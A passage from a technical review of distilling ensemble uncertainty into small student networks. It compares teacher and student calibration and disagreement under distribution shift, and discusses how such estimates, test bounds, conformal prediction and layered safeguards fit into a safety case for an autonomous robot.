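| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 87.6% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (small shift) | 79.8% | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| ARC-Easy (small shift) | 87.1% | 84.8% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| College chemistry (large shift) | 42.7% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 13.7% |
| College physics (large shift) | 44.8% | 39.6% | 12.8% | 15.7% |

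The student's accuracy falls further behind the teacher's as the shift grows, though results on the college questions vary so much between runs that this may be chance. Its calibration does not fall further behind, and as on ImageNet, teacher and student become less reliable together. College questions are also harder than elementary ones, so the table can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

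A second experiment in *Dist2ill* suggests that distillation harms calibration much more on harder problems. Zhao and colleagues sampled many answers to each mathematics problem from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then trained the model to give several answers with their probabilities in a single response. On MATH-500, which is moderately difficult, the distilled model had an ECE of 9.0%, compared with 3.2% when the original model answered each problem 100 times. On the much harder AIME competition problems, the figures were 40.2% and 19.5%. The gap grew from about 6 points to 21, even though both sets are mathematics. The repeated answers came from a single model rather than an ensemble, but the compression task is similar.

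Neither experiment preserves disagreement. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* tries to preserve it, using as its teacher one 7-billion-parameter model run with 10 to 20 different prompts. The ensemble members differ only in their prompts, so their disagreement reflects sensitivity to wording, not differences in training. The Dirichlet student was trained on Amazon product reviews and tested on three other kinds of text. Uncertainty is measured in nats.

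| Test text | Epistemic, teacher | Epistemic, student | Aleatoric, teacher | Aleatoric, student | AUROC by epistemic, teacher | AUROC by epistemic, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 47% | 82% |
| YouTube comments | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 89% | 90% |
| Yahoo questions | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 2.07 | 92% | 95% |

The student has a higher AUROC than its teacher in all three cases. However, its epistemic uncertainty is smaller than the teacher's in two of them, and its aleatoric uncertainty is several times larger in all three. On YouTube comments, epistemic uncertainty makes up about a third of the teacher's total uncertainty but only 5% of the student's. The student's total uncertainty on these comments is high, but nearly all of it is classed as noise in the data. Anyone who used this split to decide where to collect more data would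 be misled, despite the student's excellent AUROC.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. The Yahoo task has ten classes instead of two, which allows much higher entropy and makes high detection scores easier to get. On film reviews, the teacher scored slightly below chance, so the student's 82% can't have come from copying the teacher.

Calibration on familiar text was usually good. In separate tests, with each student trained and tested on the same dataset, the Dirichlet student had a lower ECE than the prompt-ensemble teacher on three of four datasets. On the fourth, YouTube comments, its ECE was 9.7%, compared with 3.1% for the teacher and 1.5% for a mean-distilled student.

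### Losses that depend on the student

Mean distillation discards the ensemble members' disagreement on every input, whether near the training data or far from it. For students trained by other methods, the evidence about the size of the disagreement is much less consistent.

| Student | Disagreement on familiar inputs | Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra, CIFAR-10 (Tran and colleagues) | 7% of the teacher's | No teacher average published |
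| Dirichlet, CIFAR-10 (Tran and colleagues) | 27% of the teacher's | No teacher average published |
| Dirichlet, CIFAR-10 (Malinin and colleagues) | Similar, with a longer tail of high scores | Higher than the teacher's |
| Segmentation (Holder and Shafique) | 94% on average, over a narrower range | Teacher not measured |
| Dirichlet, prompt ensemble | Not compared here | About 40% to 100% of the teacher's |

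No row in the table shows the simple rule's pattern of disagreement preserved on familiar inputs and reduced on unfamiliar ones, though the prompt-ensemble student might if its disagreement on product reviews matches the teacher's. The two Dirichlet students for CIFAR-10 have very different results, so the output format alone doesn't determine the outcome. Their architectures and training also differed, and nobody has worked out which difference matters.

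More independent replication would help, because Andrey Malinin is an author of the CIFAR, ImageNet, translation and dialogue studies, and the Dirichlet students that other groups trained did not always do as well.

Transfer inputs clearly affect the ranking of unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-100 comparison is good evidence of this because it changes only the images used in distillation. There is no equally clean evidence that auxiliary inputs produce the right amount of disagreement, and on CIFAR-10 they left it too high.

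Good detection after distillation doesn't prove that the student learned it from the teacher, either. As a control, *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* distils two equally accurate teachers, a five-member ensemble and a single wider network, into identical small students that learn only the average prediction. Each student's uncertainty scores moved towards its own teacher's at a distillation temperature of 4, but not at 1, which gave the best accuracy.

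The ensemble beat a student trained without a teacher by 0.073 in AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the detector used the networks' internal features. The student distilled at the higher temperature recovered most of that difference. But label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain and needs no teacher, recovered more. Most of the experiments above lack a similar control. Fathullah and Gales report distilled models that detect unfamiliar images better than a standard deep ensemble. That is useful in practice, but because detection can improve without a teacher, it is little evidence of how much a student copies.

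### Whether distance causes the loss

Most experiments compare a familiar dataset with a few unfamiliar ones, which differ in many ways besides distance. A few experiments instead vary the shift in steps. Ryabinin and colleagues plotted their results by severity on ImageNet-C, which has five levels for each corruption. As severity increased, every model became less accurate and less well calibrated, but detection improved. The Dirichlet student followed the ensemble closely throughout and was better calibrated than the mean-distilled student at the highest levels. Wang and colleagues tested their credal student on a similar version of CIFAR-10, with 15 types of corruption at five levels.

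These results suggest that detection doesn't steadily worsen with distance from the training data, at least for corrupted photographs. But AUROCs don't measure whether the student's disagreement is the right size at each level of corruption. More severe corruption also makes images harder to classify, so difficulty increases with distance.

The traffic study measures the effect of time by testing each model on network traffic from 3.5 to 35 weeks after the end of training. Its design was fixed before anyone saw the results. The student's gap behind the ensemble at detecting unknown services narrowed as the traffic changed, contrary to the prediction that it would widen. In two of three repetitions, the student overtook the ensemble after about three months on one of the two uncertainty scores, although the ensemble had 112 times as many parameters. However, these students learned only the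 ensemble's average prediction, and neither score measures disagreement between members. The result therefore contradicts a general claim that distilled uncertainty decays faster than the teacher's, but not the narrower claim about disagreement.

No published experiment appears to have compared a student's disagreement with its teacher's while controlling separately for distance from the training data and difficulty. ImageNet-C could easily support part of this test, because each photograph is available in its original form and at five levels of corruption. One could check whether the ratio of the student's mutual information to the teacher's falls as corruption increases.

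To separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty, an experiment would need pairs of shifts equally far from the training data, both detectable from the teacher's disagreement but only one detectable from its entropy. If distance causes the loss, the student should do about equally badly on both. If students mostly infer disagreement from ambiguity, as the ImageNet-O and translation results hint, the student should do much worse on the shift that entropy misses.

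## Relying on a distilled uncertainty estimate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that safety standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require one. The setting is part of the claim, so a safety case for a warehouse robot working behind a fence does not cover the same robot in a hospital corridor.

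Suppose the robot's developers want to rely on the uncertainty score of a student network distilled from an ensemble. They would argue that unfamiliar inputs raise the score and a high score makes the robot stop, so its errors on unfamiliar inputs do no serious harm. This argument depends on five premises, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
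| The teacher's members disagree on the unfamiliar inputs where an error would be dangerous | Tests of the teacher under shift |
| The student's score exceeds the alarm threshold on those inputs | Comparison with the teacher under shift, and the miss rate at the deployed threshold |
| The robot stops in time, and stopping is safe | Trials of the whole robot, including delays |
| Inputs in operation resemble the tested ones | Limits on where the robot works, and monitoring |
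| The robot's planner does not favour plans that the alarm misses | Tests on the plans that the planner selects |

Good calibration on test data supports none of these premises. A student can be well calibrated on familiar inputs even if it has lost all information about how much the teacher ensemble's members disagree, and calibration is unrelated to how quickly a robot can stop.

The members of the teacher ensemble may agree even under conditions absent from their training data. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement in an ensemble of predictors stayed low throughout the zone, and a safety filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle.

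An alarm can also be correct but too late. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 0.67 metres to stop. A half-second delay in raising the alarm and switching to the brakes adds a metre, so an alarm 1.5 metres from a person does not prevent a collision. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore treats detection and successful recovery as separate outcomes that need separate evidence.

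### What assurance guidance asks for

Paterson and colleagues' method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), builds a safety case in six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. Developers must verify the model on data the development team has not seen. They must also record their assumptions about the inputs the model will receive and monitor whether it still satisfies its safety requirements in use. If it doesn't, the system should be able to switch to another component or mode of operation. Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to build monitors that keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

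In one of their examples, a road-sign detector has to run on small hardware in a car, so the developers must store its weights at lower precision. They must then repeat the verification, because the compressed network may perform worse. The same reasoning applies to distillation. A student usually differs from its teacher much more than a compressed network differs from the original, so test results for the ensemble are not evidence about the student.

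AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning for perception and prediction, and Paterson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs further work. AMLAS therefore only partly covers a student used as a dynamics model inside a planner.

For cars, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk, but it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The August 2024 draft has sections on choosing metrics and thresholds and on architectural safety measures. Both would apply to a distilled estimate, since its developers have to justify the alarm threshold and the fallback.

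A safety case often needs a probability of failure, but *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint. A student's mutual information of 0.3 nats is not a probability of failure either. Developers can convert it into one only by measuring how often failures occur at each score under conditions like those in deployment.

Proposals for verified safety are more demanding. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model must represent its own epistemic uncertainty and the conditions under which it applies. Ideally, it also covers every safety-relevant future effect and errs towards including too many possible outcomes.

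A student that ranks inputs well could still fall far short of this. If it understates the ensemble's disagreement, the verifier checks too narrow a range of futures, and its proof may be correct but exclude the future that happens. ARIA, a British research funding agency, supports work on formal languages that represent different sources of uncertainty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to work on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error, which is the kind of quantity a verifier could use. The closest equivalent in distillation is Park and Lee's error bound, but it contains a constant that nobody knows in practice.

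### What 300 successful tests can show

Suppose the developers collect 300 unfamiliar inputs that should trigger the alarm, and all of them do. If the true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the miss rate were above 1%, 300 tests would produce at least one miss with a probability of more than 95%. Developers who see no misses in 300 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

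*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar example, in which a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. By the same calculation, confidence in that conclusion is only 63%. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is three failures per million miles.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 inputs are 30 nearly identical frames from each of ten videos, they are closer to ten tests than to 300. Ten tests without a miss only show that the miss rate is below 26%.

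More importantly, the bound applies only to the mixture of inputs that the developers tested. Suppose three of the 300 inputs show snow and the student misses half of all snowy inputs. It would still pass all three snow tests one time in eight. Passing those three tests alone shows only that the miss rate in snow is below 63%. If none of the 300 inputs show snow, the tests give no bound for snow. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the setting can change after testing, for example if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

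A safety case should state a separate bound for each kind of shift, with the number of independent tests behind it.

### Why a planner can defeat a good average

A detector that catches 99% of dangerous inputs may be adequate if the inputs arrive by chance, but it may not be if a planner chooses among many candidate actions, because the planner searches for those with a high predicted reward and a low uncertainty score.

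Suppose the student is wrongly confident about 1% of dangerous plans. If a search covers 1,000 independent dangerous plans, the probability that it meets at least one of those the student misses is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

On average, the planner meets ten dangerous plans that the student fails to flag. Suppose there are also 9,000 safe candidates, and the planner discards every plan that the student flags. A random choice among the rest would be dangerous about 0.1% of the time. But the world model may also overrate the ten missed plans, perhaps because it predicts that a shortcut through a shelf is clear. If those plans then have the highest predicted rewards, the planner will choose one of them every time. The same 99% detection rate is therefore compatible with almost any rate of dangerous choices from 0.1% to 100%.

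Real candidates are rarely independent, since many are small variations on one another. If the 1,000 plans amount to 20 distinct ones, the probability of meeting a missed plan falls to 18% per decision, but it rises to 87% over ten decisions in different situations.

Testing alone is unlikely to remove this risk. If a search covers 1,000 independent dangerous plans, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 to keep the chance of missing any of them below 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent tests without a miss.

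Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that good calibration on average does not prove calibration on the plans selected for execution. How much planners exploit model errors in practice is less clear. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of executed plans with the return the agent received. All the planners were too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. A planner that combined gradient-based optimisation with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone did, which is some evidence that a more sophisticated optimiser does not necessarily make exploitation worse. But every planner searched for high predicted returns, so the result doesn't show how much of the optimism came from searching. Some of it also came from a value estimate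 that was optimistic by design.

One remedy is to limit the search. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate actions near those the robot's usual policy would take, because implausible actions lead to prediction errors that a planner can exploit. This makes missed plans rarer among the candidates, but it also excludes good plans that are unusual.

Another option is to score all the candidates with the student and run the full ensemble only on the chosen plan. With 1,000 candidates and a student that needs 13% of the ensemble's computation, this check raises the total from 13% to 13.1% of the computation needed to run the ensemble on every candidate. If the ensemble rejects the plan, the robot should try only a few alternatives before it stops, because repeated attempts amount to a search for plans whose uncertainty the ensemble also underestimates.

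### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction may seem to solve these problems, because it gives a guarantee for any model, however poor. The standard version works as follows:

1. Choose a score for how wrong a prediction is, such as the distance between the robot's predicted and actual positions.
2. Compute the score on n calibration examples that the model did not train on.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, and set the threshold q to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order.

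With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. A new example's score is then at most q with probability at least 90%. This relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.

A shift breaks this symmetry. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the problem using two groups of inputs, one with larger scores than the other. Suppose the robot's position error is spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm by day and between 0 and 40 cm at night. If 90% of the calibration examples come from the day, the threshold for 90% coverage is about 9.7 cm. This covers 97% of errors by day but only 24% at night. If the robot starts working half its hours at night, coverage falls from 90% to 61%.

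Conformal prediction can also set the alarm threshold for disagreement, as in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. The calibration data there are all familiar, since nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar inputs but not misses on unfamiliar ones. Even a random score would satisfy it with α = 5%, while setting off the alarm on only about 5% of inputs, whether familiar or unfamiliar.

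If the calibration data include labelled failures, the threshold can instead limit how often the filter accepts a failure. This guarantee also assumes exchangeability. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that when the model's features don't distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one, a filter that rarely accepts the dangerous action must also reject the safe one.

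Several methods relax the assumption of exchangeability, each with a drawback. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration example by the ratio of its probability density in deployment to its density in calibration. If the robot will work half its hours at night, each night example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each day example 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This restores the guarantee if the developers know the ratio, which they can estimate if they have many unlabelled inputs from deployment. But the method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and a slippery floor would change it. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the deployment inputs must also fall within the range covered by the calibration data, so weighting cannot make up for a complete lack of night examples.

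The standard weights also assume that the deployment distribution does not depend on the training data, a condition discussed in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024). This assumption fails for a planner, because the planner chooses the next inputs using a model trained on those data.

If the developers don't know the shift but can limit its size, robust conformal prediction still gives a guarantee. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares it with adaptive conformal inference, which allows any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. The adaptive method raises the threshold after each miss and lowers it slightly otherwise. With λ for the size of the adjustment, the share of misses over T steps differs from the target α by at most

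(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

For a target of 5% and λ = 0.05, the share of errors above the threshold can exceed the target by at most 20/T after T steps, so it is at most 7% after 1,000 steps. These misses can still cluster. If errors have been small for a long time, the threshold is low, and up to about 20 misses could then occur in a row while the robot crosses an oil spill. The method ends such a run by raising the threshold to infinity, which covers every possible error but gives the robot no limit on the size of the next one.

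Cao and Bansal replace disagreement in this method with the gap between each prediction and the next observation. The gap grew as soon as their simulated car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. They also cap the threshold to limit how cautious the filter can become. Their guarantee for the capped version again assumes that new drives are exchangeable with the calibration drives. The gap also comes too late to prevent harm from the first bad prediction.

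### Designs that add other safeguards

No choice of threshold can fix an uncertainty score that is low on inputs where it should be high, so developers need safeguards that don't depend entirely on the student. Four options are practical with current methods.

**Referring inputs to the full ensemble.** The student handles every input and passes the uncertain ones to its teacher, the full ensemble. Hydra's CIFAR-10 student needs about 13% of the ensemble's computation, so referring 5% of inputs brings the average to about 18%. However, an input never reaches the ensemble if the student is wrongly confident about it. If the student refers 90% of dangerous inputs and the ensemble flags 95% of those, the robot stops on only 85.5% of dangerous inputs. Stopping on every referral would raise this to 90% but cause many more unnecessary stops. Lowering the referral threshold would send more dangerous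 inputs to the ensemble, and referring 20% of all inputs would still need only about 33% of the ensemble's computation.

Average computation can also be misleading. If fog raises the referral rate to 60%, computation rises to 73% just when a slow response is most dangerous, so the hardware must be able to handle the worst case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) found that very few papers report how long detection takes, and even fewer report the worst-case time.

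A distance-based detector, which raises an alarm when an input is far from every transfer input, could flag an input on which the student is wrongly confident. But unfamiliar objects can share textures and shapes with familiar ones, which makes them hard for any detector based on learned features to recognise as unfamiliar. A distance-based detector may also stop the robot over harmless differences. Hodge and colleagues repeat the example of a robot that learned in buildings with white ceilings and becomes uncertain under black ones.

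If the student and the detector each miss 10% of dangerous inputs and their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous inputs will get past both, but if they miss the same inputs, 10% still will. Independence is especially doubtful if the detector uses the student's features, so the developers should build the detector on a different network and measure how often both fail on the same input.

**Restricting the operating domain.** The developers can allow the robot to work only in conditions they have tested, such as dry floors and good lighting. Simple sensors can check some of these limits without a neural network. Restricting the domain is probably the most dependable option, but it makes the robot less useful, and unfamiliar inputs can still occur inside the permitted domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that a car may encounter within its permitted domain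 but that appears in too few training images for the model to learn.

**Auditing the student in use.** The developers run the full ensemble on a random 1% of the inputs from deployment and compare its disagreement with the student's estimate of it. The audit can run later on a server, so it doesn't slow the robot. It can reveal kinds of input that nobody thought to test, which can then serve as new transfer inputs. But it finds problems only after they occur, and it takes time to find rare ones. If the student fails on one input in 10,000, the audit will find an average of one failure per million inputs, or about one every 28 hours of operation at ten inputs per second. It also cannot reveal an error that the ensemble shares.

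| Option | Added computation, as share of running the ensemble on every input | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Refer 5% of inputs | 5% | Inputs on which the student is wrongly confident |
| Distance-based detector | Depends on the feature network | Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features, and changes that the input does not show |
| Restricted domain | Almost none | Rare inputs inside the domain |
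| Audit 1% of inputs | 1%, not in real time | Harm before the audit finds the problem, and errors that the ensemble shares |

None of these options would reliably detect a change in friction that the ensemble has not learned to recognise. To detect such a change, the robot needs a check on its prediction errors, like Cao and Bansal's, or a sensor that measures wheel slip directly.

### Accepting the estimate as one layer

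Distilled estimates can fail, but rejecting them for that reason would be too strict. They take so little computation that a system can run them on every input, and several of the students in the previous section ranked unfamiliar inputs almost as well as their teachers. Without a student, a system that can't run a full ensemble might have only the entropy of a single network to rely on. But Hodge and colleagues note that even a component that is right 99% of the time doesn't make a system safe, and they recommend redundant monitoring.

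The more modest claim is that the student reduces harm under the shifts on which the developers have tested it. Suppose unfamiliar conditions would otherwise cause ten collisions per million hours, eight of them under tested shifts. If the alarm prevents at least 90% of those eight, the safety case can count on 7.2 fewer collisions, leaving 0.8 under the tested shifts and two under all the others. Applying the 90% to all ten would give a total of one instead of 2.8. If 2.8 is too many, the other safeguards have to reduce it further. The figure of two is uncertain because nobody can measure precisely how often unanticipated conditions will occur.

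*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges a monitor partly by its residual hazard, the danger that remains once the monitor is in use, and notes that a good monitor should not make the system less available. Residual hazard and availability are better criteria than AUROC for deciding whether to include a distilled estimate. If a student stops the robot every few minutes, operators will probably ignore the alarm or switch it off.

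An extra layer can also make a system less safe if the developers relax the other layers in response. They might let the robot move faster or work at night because they expect the student to detect any problem. Such a change needs its own evidence, because it increases the harm from a missed alarm and exposes the student to inputs on which its score may be least reliable.
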